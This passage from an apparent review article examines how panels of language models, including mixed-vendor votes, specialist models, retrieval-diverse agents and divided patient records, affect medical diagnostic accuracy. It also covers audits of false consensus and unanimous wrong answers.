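The study has no repeated-sampling control, so part of the gain in the top five may come from having more lists, not more vendors.

Adding one physician's list improved the results of all five models, although four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding even the weakest model to a group of physicians generally helped slightly. In a group of fixed size, including either of the two best models helped more than including another physician.

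### Errors that physicians and models do not share

A less accurate physician can improve a model's results only by recognising diseases that the model misses. The table shows how often this happened, and how often models recognised diseases that physicians missed. A diagnosis counts as missed if it is not on the list of five. The ranges cover the five models.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Who else might list it | How often they did |
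|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians combined | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

A physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30–38% of the cases that a model missed. Physicians' and models' errors therefore overlap, as they would if some cases were hard for everyone. The correlation between a physician's errors and a model's works out to about 0.3 for both the most and the least accurate model on this measure. Even so, the most accurate model and one physician between them listed the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone.

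Physicians and models also tend to give different wrong answers. Models agreed with one another on the first-ranked diagnosis more often than they agreed with physicians, and the gap was especially wide when both were wrong. This matters for the scoring formula because a wrong disease gets many points only if several members name it.

The data do not show why the errors differ. Physicians may have learned things from patients that models have not learned from text, but individual lapses would also make physicians' wrong answers vary. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over typical ones. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit on what to expect in practice.

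### Two smaller studies from 2024

Some of the same researchers had already tested an unweighted version of the method on 200 cases from the platform. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024) used the same 1/*r* formula to combine answers from GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Cohere's Command. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five.

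Command was by far the weakest model, with an accuracy of 39.5%. The paper reports the result for every combination, so we can see the effect of adding Command to each panel.

| Other members | Without Command | With Command |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 58.5% | 58.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| PaLM 2 and Llama 2 | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 77.0% | 79.0% |
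| GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 | 77.0% | 78.0% |

Adding Command lowered accuracy in two combinations and raised it in five, including all four with GPT-4. The formula may explain the losses, because it gives a first choice a full point whichever model makes it. In a panel of two, Command's top choices can therefore push the other model's fourth and fifth choices off the combined list. With more members, a correct diagnosis is more likely to appear on several models' lists and so stay on the combined one. But each change amounts to only one to four cases, so chance could explain many of them.

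Barabucci and colleagues emphasise the rise from 59.0% for the average single model to 75.3% for the average panel of three. GPT-4 alone scored 72.0%, so a hospital that already used it would have gained about three percentage points from an average panel of three and seven from the best one.

Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48 short cases. Each model read the others' analyses and could change its answer before Llama 3.1 identified the majority, so the votes were not fully independent. The panel's first diagnosis was right in 47 cases, compared with 46 for Claude, 45 for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini. On whether the patient needed urgent care, the panel was right in 44 cases and Claude alone in 45. The models' most common triage error was overestimating urgency,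 and a vote cannot correct an error when most members make it.

Newer work has superseded both studies. Zöller and colleagues used more than ten times as many cases as Barabucci and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues moved on to teams of 2025 models that discuss each case. Researchers also now use stricter baselines. For example, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares each three-model vote with its best member instead of with the members' average.

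### When two weaker members outvote a better one

Independent errors do not guarantee that a panel will beat its best member. Suppose three members choose between two options, make errors independently, and are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. All three are right in 44.1% of cases. The strongest member and exactly one of the others are right in 37.8%, and only the two weaker members are right in 4.9%. The majority is therefore right in 86.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the strongest member alone.

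The two weaker members outvote the strongest in 13% of cases, and they are wrong in 62% of those cases. Each would need to be 75% accurate for the vote to match the strongest member's accuracy.

Three copies of the 90% member would do better, even if their errors were closely correlated. In the shared-draw model, an error correlation of 0.8 means that the members give one common answer in 80% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority is then right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 97.2% = 91.4% of cases.

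Weighting the votes removes the harm. For independent members choosing between two options, the best weight for a member with accuracy *p* is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This gives the strongest member a weight of 2.20 and each weaker member 0.85. The two weaker members total 1.69, so they cannot overrule the strongest, and the panel's accuracy is 90%, the same as the strongest member's alone. Adding a third weaker member, also independent and 70% accurate, lets the weaker members overrule the strongest when all three agree, and the panel's accuracy rises to 91.0%.

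A good supervisor could gain much more, because it can weigh the members' reasons as well as their past accuracy. The table shows how much it could gain from each panel.

| Panel | Majority vote | Best weighted vote | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90%, 70% and 70% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| Three copies at 90%, error correlation 0.8 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 92.0% |

The first panel's members disagree in 55% of cases, and the strongest member is right in about 83% of those. A supervisor helps only if it is right more often than that in disputed cases. If it is, the panel with the weaker members has far more room to improve than the panel of three copies.

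The number of possible answers also matters. Suppose each question has four options, each member's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones, and the strongest member decides when all three answers differ. The first panel is then right in 92.2% of cases, because the two weaker members seldom choose the same wrong option. If they never did, it would be right in 94.9%. These figures are optimistic, because real models often choose the same plausible wrong answer. But they help explain why a weak member can be useful in open-ended diagnosis and harmful on yes/no questions.

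### Votes among current models

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested votes among twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, were a smaller and a larger one from each of six providers. The smaller models were on average 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the larger ones. A vote among all twelve was right on 88.0% of questions, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, because majorities of weaker models sometimes outvoted it.

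The best committee of four reached 89.4%, at 3.1 times the cost. Nananukul and Kejriwal found it by trying every possible committee on the same questions used to score it, so 89.4% is the upper limit for any method of choosing four members, and a hospital should not expect to reach it.

Two other studies found similarly small gains. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best five-model panel scored 92.5% by voting on 359 multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. The winning panel included the tiny Qwen-3.5-0.8B alongside Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4-Fast. The tiny model may add knowledge that the others lack, or it may have broken ties correctly by chance, since this search too chose the panel using the same questions that it was scored on.

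In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), votes on medical questions scored between 72.2% and 78.9%, depending on which models took part, while the best single model scored 77.7%. The worst group of voters therefore scored 5.5 points below that model, and the best group scored 1.2 points above it. The models did better when they reviewed one another's reasoning than when they only voted, which supports the idea that judging the reasons behind an answer can recover some of what a simple vote loses.

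### Choosing members by the information they add

A developer who can use only a few models has to balance accuracy against variety. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if the models' errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, they proposed choosing the panel whose answers have the highest mutual information with the correct answer.

Mutual information measures how much the answers reduce uncertainty about the truth, and it falls much faster than accuracy. A yes/no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty. If errors are equally common whether the correct answer is yes or no, a model with 83.1% accuracy removes 0.34 bits of that uncertainty, and a model with 66.0% accuracy removes only 0.08.

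The method starts with an empty panel and adds one model at a time. At each step it uses questions with known answers to calculate how much new information each remaining model would contribute, then adds the one that contributes most. If errors do not depend on whether the correct answer is yes or no, the contribution of model *j* to a panel *S* is

I(*Y*; *X_j*) − I(*X_j*; *X_S*) + I(*E_j*; *E_S*),

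where *Y* is the correct answer, *X* stands for the models' answers, *E* for their errors, and I for mutual information. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises answers that repeat the panel's. The third partly reverses this penalty, because knowing how errors go together helps in working out the truth. An exact copy of the 83.1% model would contribute 0.34 − 1 + 0.66 = 0 bits, as it should.

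In one run on MedMCQA questions converted to yes/no form, the method chose GPT-5-chat first and GPT-4.1 second. It then added Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini-2.5-flash, whose accuracies ranged from 77.4% down to 72.9%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have filled the first four places with OpenAI models. A version without the third term gave so much weight to differences in answers that it chose much weaker models, with Llama-3.1-8b (66.0% accuracy) second and GPT-4.1-nano (66.8%) third.

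Averaged over all runs, the panel of five models chosen by the full method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9% in the run just described. The panel of the most accurate models was therefore no better than GPT-5-chat, one of its members, and the panel chosen by the full method was better than GPT-5-chat by only about half a percentage point.

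These panels combined their models' answers with a lookup table rather than a simple majority vote. For each pattern of answers, the table gave the correct answer that had been more common in about 6,700 training items. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but twelve can produce 4,096, many of which are rare or absent in the training items. This is part of the reason performance got worse with all twelve models. A hospital using the method would need many cases with known answers, and would have to repeat the selection when vendors replaced their models.

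### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Outside medicine, researchers disagree about whether a panel should mix models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made mixing popular. In its design, several models each write an answer, and an aggregator model merges these into one. A panel of open models outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with reference answers.

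In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the six models with six answers from the best one, a method they call Self-MoA. The judge preferred Self-MoA's merged answers to the reference answers 65.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the mixed panel's. The best model scored 53.1% alone, while the six models averaged 37.3%, so mixing had given the aggregator much weaker answers to work with.

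They then varied the members and the temperature in over 70 panels and estimated how the members' average accuracy and the diversity of their answers affected results on three tests. Both helped, but accuracy helped more. On general knowledge questions, raising accuracy by one standard deviation improved the result by 2.6 points, and raising diversity by one standard deviation improved it by 1.8. For predicting what a computer program does, the gains were 4.5 and 1.4 points.

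Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to mixing models in *X-MAS*. They tested 27 models on five panel jobs, such as answering, revising and evaluating, and gave each job to a model that had done well at it. The table compares the mixed panels with the best single-model version of each of four panel designs. The medical questions came from PubMedQA.

| Panel design | Maths, best single model | Maths, mixed | Medicine, best single model | Medicine, mixed |
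|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 83.2% | 88.4% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 85.2% | 88.4% | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| DyLAN | 81.6% | 88.8% | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| X-MAS-Proto | 82.0% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

Mixing models added three to eight points in maths but almost nothing in medicine. The four candidate models included one trained for maths and one for programming, but none trained for medicine. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues combined an ordinary chat model with one trained to reason at length. The medical gains were larger, at 1.2 to 5.2 points.

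The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both choose models for their ability, Ye and colleagues for each job within the panel and Li and colleagues for each kind of question. When Ye and colleagues instead assigned models to jobs arbitrarily in five ways, three of the panels did slightly better in maths than the single-model panels, but one scored only 24.8%.

Li and colleagues also found that mixing sometimes helps. When they pooled the three kinds of question and did not tell the panel which kind it was answering, two of 13 mixed panels beat repeated answers from the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. A hospital that does not know which model is best for the next patient may be in a similar position.

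Another of their experiments shows that an added model may need to be close in ability to the first. They merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on general knowledge questions, then added answers from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised accuracy by around two points. Adding DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which was about five points less accurate, lowered it by more than one and a half points.

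In 2026, Ferreira and colleagues also found that accuracy in mixed-model debates mainly tracked the members' ability. But Nananukul and Kejriwal, in their exam votes, and Turkmen and colleagues, in their panels, did not compare the results with repeated answers from their best model. It therefore remains uncertain whether, for current models on medical questions, adding a model from a second vendor helps more than running the best model again.

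## Panels whose members differ in training or in the evidence they see

Using models from different vendors is one way to get panel members that make different mistakes. A developer can also train a member on medical data, or give it documents, scans or test results that the other members lack. Both changes alter a member more fundamentally than a persona does, and neither requires a second general model.

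### Specialties trained into copies of one model

Fine-tuning, or continued training, on medical text can teach a model facts that no prompt could bring out. But models fine-tuned from the same original keep most of what it had learned, including its mistakes.

Suppose three members start from one model that is right in 80% of cases. A developer fine-tunes one on cardiology, one on lung medicine and one on neurology, and each field supplies a third of the cases. If fine-tuning halves a member's errors in its own field and changes nothing else, each member is now right 83.3% of the time. The majority is still right 80% of the time, because whenever one member has learned the correct answer, the other two repeat the original model's mistake and outvote it. A program that sent each case to the member trained in that field would be right 90% of the time.

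Fine-tuning a model for one field also changes its answers in other fields, sometimes for the worse. None of the studies of the medical panels described so far measured whether fine-tuning copies of one model for different specialties makes their errors less alike.

### A radiologist persona and a model that reads the scan

Training can change how a panel member uses its evidence, but it can't supply evidence the member never receives. Suppose 1,000 people have an X-ray after a fall, and 100 of them have a fracture. The written reports miss 10 of the fractures, nothing else in the records points to those 10, and the other 990 reports are correct. A panel with surgeon, radiologist and family doctor personas reads only the written records. The radiologist persona may write more fluently about fractures, but it has no more information than the other two, so all three will miss the same 10 fractures.

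The mutual information from the previous section gives a general form of this limit. If *Y* is the correct diagnosis, *R* is the written record and *X*₁ to *X_n* are the members' answers, then

I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X_n*) ≤ I(*Y*; *R*),

however many personas the panel has.

In this example, a model that reads the X-rays themselves then joins the panel. It finds six of the 10 missed fractures but also wrongly detects a fracture in 45 of the 900 people without one. In a vote, the three personas outvote it every time, so the panel gains nothing. If the panel instead accepts every fracture the image model detects, it gains six correct diagnoses and 45 false alarms. A better use of the disagreement is to have someone look again at the 51 disputed X-rays. The personas could not have picked out those 51 cases from the 910 whose reports mention no fracture.

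### Small specialist models for heart tests

In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a panel of this kind, called HetMedAgent. One specialist model reads the written report of a heart ultrasound (echocardiogram), and another reads the image of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each writes a short diagnosis. The two models are tiny by current standards, with 9.7 million and 46.3 million weights. Each was trained on about 10,000 expert-annotated examples. A general model, GPT-4o in the main tests, reads both diagnoses along with the patient's history and makes the decision. If a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

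The test set contained 613 cases from 514 heart patients. The tasks were to predict whether a patient would enter hospital with heart disease within 180 days, whether the cause would be heart failure, and whether a future stay would last at least six days. Wang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

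| General model combined with | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No specialist model | 0.671 |
| ECG model | 0.734 |
| Echocardiogram model | 0.752 |
| Both | 0.798 |

The two specialists' separate gains add up to 0.144, not much more than the 0.127 gain from using both, so they seem to contribute mostly different information. Replacing GPT-4o with five other general models gave averages between 0.764 and 0.791, so the choice of general model mattered less on these tasks than having the specialists.

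It is unclear how much of the gain came from the specialists' training, because Wang and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4o received the ultrasound report and the ECG when it was tested alone. If it did not, part of the gain came from the test results. This uncertainty matters most for the echocardiogram model, which adds the most but reads only text, which GPT-4o could have read too.

A fairer comparison is with MedAgents, the role-based panel, which received the same inputs and averaged 0.755. HetMedAgent scored 0.043 higher, about a third of its lead over GPT-4o alone. Part of its lead over MedAgents depends on labels indicating how much weight the general model should give each specialist. Without these labels, HetMedAgent averaged 0.777, only 0.022 above MedAgents. The two panels may also have run on different underlying models. Six language models with medical training, given the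 same inputs, averaged between 0.669 and 0.732. Their scores are weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because the study did not test the same models without it.

The weights are meant to reflect both confidence and conflict. Specialist *i* receives a weight proportional to

*c_i*(1 − *δ_i*),

where *c_i* is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the specialist assigned to the words it wrote, and *δ_i* measures how far its finding differs in meaning from the others'. With only two specialists, *δ* is the same for both and cancels out. The weights in the heart experiments therefore depended only on the specialists' certainty about their wording, which, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is not the same as clinical correctness.

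Disagreement still affected which cases the system marked for clinician review. With a fixed threshold, it marked 114 of the 613 cases (18.6%) and performed better on the rest, so the uncertainty measure picked out harder cases. But a difference in meaning between findings is a poor sign of conflict when members see different evidence, because an ultrasound that finds an enlarged heart chamber and an ECG that finds an irregular rhythm can both be right. No clinician took part in the study, so when Wang and colleagues tested a threshold that adjusts to clinicians' corrections, they used the known outcomes as the corrections.

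*Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which a general medical model makes the final decision using specialist models' output and its own knowledge. The work is divided this way because general medical models do worse than specialist models on narrow diagnostic tests.

### A different library for each agent

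Members can also run on the same model but retrieve evidence from different sources. BLUEmed, a system by You, Tran and colleagues (2026), checks clinical notes for a wrong medical term, such as "atrial flutter" in place of "atrial fibrillation". One agent retrieves passages from the Mayo Clinic's health pages and the other from WebMD, a consumer health site. This is meant to keep both agents from retrieving the same misleading passage.

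Each agent first judges the note alone. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and replies. A judge agent, whose prompt does not include the note, then decides from the arguments and from passages retrieved from both sources. A set of fixed rules called the safety layer then checks the verdict. Most of these rules can only clear a note that the judge has flagged, for example when neither agent has named both a wrong term and its replacement.

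The test used 597 notes, 311 of which contained an error. The table converts the published percentages for GPT-4o, prompted without worked examples, into numbers of notes.

| Method | Errors caught (of 311) | False alarms (of 286) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with Mayo Clinic | 181 | 117 | 58.6% |
| One agent with WebMD | 193 | 134 | 57.8% |
| Debate without documents | 270 | 226 | 55.3% |
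| Full BLUEmed system | 193 | 75 | 67.7% |

The full system caught the same number of errors as the single agent with WebMD, and its only advantage was that it raised 59 fewer false alarms. The safety layer is designed to remove false alarms, so its rules may explain much of the gain that You and colleagues attribute to combining retrieval with debate.

The published comparisons cannot settle this because none runs the full system without the safety layer. You and colleagues also do not test a single agent that reads both sources, or two agents that read the same source, which would isolate the effect of using different sources. They call for finer-grained tests of the components. The result also depends heavily on the underlying model. The full system scored 69.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash but 59.6% with GPT-5.2.

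Two health websites for the general public probably agree on most points, so this is a mild form of diversity. The collections differ more in *LatentDx* (2026), where an agent at each hospital searches that hospital's private patient records. For a rare disease, one hospital may hold the only similar case. The agents send compact numerical signals instead of clinical text to a host agent, which makes the diagnosis.

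### When no member has the whole record

Dividing a patient's record among the agents also gives them different evidence, but it creates a new kind of error. Suppose a panel must decide whether a patient can have surgery today. One agent sees the scans and another the blood tests, and both find no reason to wait. The third sees the medication list, which includes a strong blood thinner, and says no. The panel votes two to one to operate, although the two agents in favor would probably change their answers if they knew about the drug.

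Psychologists call a group task a hidden profile when the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that human groups talk much more about the facts they share than about those only one member knows. It also found that groups facing a hidden profile reach the right answer less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

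*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 language models on 65 tasks in which the relevant facts were split among agents. Only some of the tasks were about healthcare. In one task, the agents choose an evacuation route. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does alone. On average, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. In a smaller test with three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, and people who had all the facts scored 60.4%.

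The agents could use the scattered facts once one of them had mentioned them, but they seldom asked what the others knew. Simple communication rules improved the results considerably. These tasks exaggerate the harm that dividing a record usually does, because their designers chose shared facts that point to the wrong answer.

Accuracy falls less on medical questions without that trap. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided patient records among agents by type of clinical information. All agents knew the patient's main complaint and demographic details. When these shared facts were enough to answer the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.3% with the whole record to 87.8% with a divided one. When the agents also needed one another's facts, it fell from 91.0% to 79.7%.

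So there is no reason to divide a record that one agent could read in full. Division makes sense when the members cannot all have the same evidence, for example because hospitals are not allowed to exchange records, or when some of the evidence takes special training to read, as an ECG does.

### Combining facts as well as answers

Wan and colleagues then added false facts that all supported the same wrong answer, some to the shared information and some to one agent's private part of the record. The table shows how often three ways of combining the agents' work still led to the right answer.

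| Model and method | Shared facts sufficient | Private facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vote | 23.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, manager agent | 65.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fact checking | 76.6% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, vote | 32.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, manager agent | 87.1% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, fact checking | 90.0% | 87.1% |

The vote did worst because most agents had seen the false shared facts and lacked the private ones that contradicted them. A manager agent that coordinates the others did much better. Wan and colleagues' fact-checking method first looks for agents whose evidence conflicts and asks the rest for facts that support either side. It then checks the shared facts one by one, builds a corrected record, and answers from it. With Gemini, the method did little better than the manager, so a stronger model may have less need for these steps.

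When agents share facts, they also spread false ones, much as the rib gaps spread through the mixed-vendor discussion of MME-14. Wan and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the agents had answered correctly but left false facts in their shared record. A model wrote a broader clinical plan from each record, and 43% of these plans were inconsistent with plans based on the true facts. A panel that keeps notes for later decisions therefore needs checks on both the notes and the answer.

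A doctor who reads the panel's output needs to know which evidence each agent saw. Otherwise, the doctor cannot tell whether a dissenting agent has reasoned badly or has seen a test result that the others lack. *Within the MDT Room* (2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians about diagnostic debates among agents, and all eight had trouble following which agent had used which evidence.

### Leaving the disagreement to the doctor

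In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026) propose a system that keeps the panel members' different answers instead of merging them into one. MEDLEY sends the same written case to more than 30 language models and groups their diagnoses by how many models suggest each one. A diagnosis is primary if at least 30% of the models suggest it, an alternative if 10–29% do, and a minority view if fewer do. The doctor sees all three groups, with notes on the models behind each diagnosis, so a correct suggestion from only one model stays visible.

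The drawback is a longer list. For a case of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, the models produced 58 alternatives, some of them implausible. Every model reads the same text, so a minority view cannot come from evidence the others lack. It may come from different training or from chance, and MEDLEY has no repeated runs that could separate the two.

Noting where a model comes from may not help much either. To illustrate the idea, Abtahi and colleagues invent a patient with familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, and only a regional model recognises it. But when they tested models on that disease, European models mentioned it 2.0 times per model and American models 5.6 times.

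The test used 12 synthetic cases, and Abtahi and colleagues state that the results do not measure diagnostic accuracy. The results still give a reason for caution about consensus. In six cases, the primary diagnosis in the results table differs from the disease the case is named after. For the case named after Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, the table lists post-traumatic stress disorder, with 90% consensus. The paper does not explain these differences, and some of the listed diagnoses, such as heart failure in the sarcoidosis case, could be complications of the named disease. But average consensus was 86% in these six cases and 63% in the other six, so if the case names are the correct diagnoses, the models agreed more, on average, when they missed the underlying disease.

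## What records of panel discussions show about agreement

A panel can end in unanimous agreement because its members each reached the same diagnosis independently, or because most of them adopted it from another member. The final answers look the same either way, so researchers need a record of the discussion to tell which happened.

### An audit of six panel designs

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested six panel designs, including MedAgents, MDAgents and MAC, on six sets of medical questions. Three sets contain only text and three are about images. They ran each design on 100 questions from each set with each of four underlying models, for a total of 14,400 cases. The models in the revised version of the study include GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. All members of a panel ran on the same model.

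To define the failures, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to describe what went wrong in 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts condensed its descriptions into ten types. Two experts then labelled another 360 logs independently. They found no further types, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.76. For the full audit, Gemini-3-Flash read each discussion at fixed points and recorded which failures had occurred. The table shows six of the ten types.

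| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| The roles do not fit the case (three designs that choose roles for each case) | 22.7% |
| A member writes generic text without specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| Members repeat their first views | 98.4% |
| The merged answer follows a role's authority instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The merged answer ignores contradictions between members' reasons | 5.5% |
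| The panel drops a correct minority view | 5.1% |

A case counts if the failure occurs anywhere in it, so designs with more agents and rounds have more chances to fail. The automated auditor was also somewhat too strict. Clinical experts reviewed 200 steps it had flagged and 200 it had not. They rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures it had missed.

Unsuitable roles were mainly a problem in pathology. The rate was 78.7% for questions about pathology images, but 7.4% and 2.5% for the two sets of radiology images. For one slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

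The figure for generic text needs more caution. Judging by the published accuracy scores, the experts confirmed only 12 or 15 of the 20 flags they reviewed for this failure. One design, HealthcareAgent, had a rate of 91.4%, but its reviewers check for ethical problems, emergencies and errors and do not represent medical specialties. The rate for the other five designs works out to roughly 30%, and two of those also use general medical experts. If we count contributions instead of cases, the auditor flagged about 13% of the agents' first analyses. This lower rate is easier to reconcile with the Tübingen study, where nearly every persona's answer contained material from its specialty.

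Repetition is the most common failure, but it is often harmless because members who start with the right answer are only restating it. One log shows how it can do harm. An agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct option, A, but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a view of an operation. Later contributions built on this description, and the panel ended in unanimous agreement on B, so the final votes don't show that an agent had first chosen A.

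Deference to a role's authority matters especially in same-model panels. In a discussion of a pelvic CT scan, two specialist agents still favoured answer A in the second round, but the merging agent followed the radiologist persona and answered B. Doctors have reason to defer to a radiologist who has spent years reading scans, but this persona ran on the same weights as the two agents that disagreed with it, so its title was no evidence of better judgment.

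Members can also agree on an answer for reasons that cannot all be true. Three specialist agents chose option E on a question about cancer staging but relied on incompatible rules for classifying lymph nodes. The merging agent treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

This failure occurred in 3.4% of first merged reports, 53.2% of second ones and 69.8% of third ones. Zhu and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that merging agents increasingly accept earlier discussion without checking it. Selection could explain part of the rise, because panels hold later rounds mainly on cases they could not settle at first.

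### How often the panels agreed on a wrong answer

Discussion did little to improve accuracy. Across all 2,395 combinations of question and model, a single answer was correct 73.7% of the time, while the six panel designs scored between 70.2% and 74.3%. The best design produced only 15 more correct answers than the single-answer approach.

Three of the designs (MedAgents, MAC and ColaCare) start another round if the panel has not reached consensus. By the audit's counts, only 545 of their 7,185 cases went to a second round of merging. The three designs answered 1,871 cases wrongly. Even if that includes all 545 second-round cases, the panels settled on a wrong answer in the first round in at least 1,326 of the other 6,640 cases, or 20%. The 20% is not an estimate for hospital patients, because the questions range from routine to very hard and one of the text models is small.

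The audit also suggests that only a minority of wrong answers came from outvoting a member who was right. The panels were wrong in about 27% of cases, and the auditor found a lost correct minority in 5.1% of cases, or about one for every five wrong answers. In most of the other wrong answers, probably no member proposed the correct one. Most errors of the Tübingen personas' vote were also of this kind. Better protection for minority views would help with some errors, but not with those where no member holds the correct view.

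### Eight identical answers from one model

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines unanimity in a system that samples eight answers to each question from one model with the same prompt, so the answers differ in neither persona nor vendor. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B. Separate tests used Llama-3.1-8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which has medical training.

If the eight answers differ, the system searches a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and generates eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds. The table shows how often all eight of Qwen3-8B's answers agreed in the first round, and how often the unanimous answer was wrong.

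| Test | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| Medicine questions from MMLU-Pro | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, all members gave the same answer on 746 questions, and that answer was wrong on 100 of them. If eight members were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, all eight would be wrong on fewer than three questions in a million.

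The difference arises because repeated samples measure how likely a model is to give an answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight runs will all give it.

The 79% on MedXpertQA shows that unanimous answers can be very unreliable when a test is too hard for the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy there was close to guessing, yet it gave eight identical answers to more than a quarter of the questions. A better model makes fewer such errors on a given test. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, for example, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. All three models are small, so these percentages do not apply directly to panels using the largest current models.

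Wang and colleagues did not test personas, but the shared failures in Tübingen suggest that specialist titles would often not prevent this kind of false unanimity.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

The same study tested whether searching for contrary evidence could reveal which unanimous answers were wrong. The model first wrote two to four search queries for evidence that might contradict the answer, and the system retrieved up to eight documents. The model then answered the question eight more times with these documents in the prompt. A devil's-advocate instruction told it to re-examine the earlier answer critically, but to change it only if the evidence warranted it. The researchers counted an answer as overturned if it was no longer the majority answer.

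Three control conditions separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the documents. The table gives the published MedQA percentages as numbers of questions.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers overturned (of 100) | Correct answers overturned (of 646) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Evidence against the answer | 14 | 27 |
| Devil's advocate | None | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's advocate | Unrelated | 1 | 1 |
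| Neutral | Evidence against the answer | 12 | 23 |

Without documents, the devil's-advocate instruction overturned none of the 746 answers. The model had the same weights and question as before, and no new information to make another option more plausible. The wording of the instruction also contributed to this result, because it required good evidence for changing an answer but supplied none. A more forceful instruction might have changed some answers, including correct ones.

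The result is a reason to doubt panels that rely on a sceptic persona. The sceptic may raise objections, but if it has only the same case information and model weights as the other agents, they may have no good reason to change their answers. Giving it a search tool or a test result that the others lack would probably help more than telling it to disagree.

Even with documents, the test missed 86 of the 100 wrong answers. Wrong answers were about three times as likely as correct ones to change, but there were so many more correct answers that they made up 27 of the 41 that changed. The error rate was 13.4% before the test and 12.2% among the 705 answers that survived it, so passing the test is weak evidence that an answer is right.

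Wang and colleagues got better results with a more detailed score, which combined the share of the eight new answers that kept the original choice with a measure of whether the original explanations supported one another. They used half the questions to set a threshold. In the other half, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and left the rest for a clinician. Of the answers it gave, 9.0% were wrong.

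### How discussion makes answers more alike

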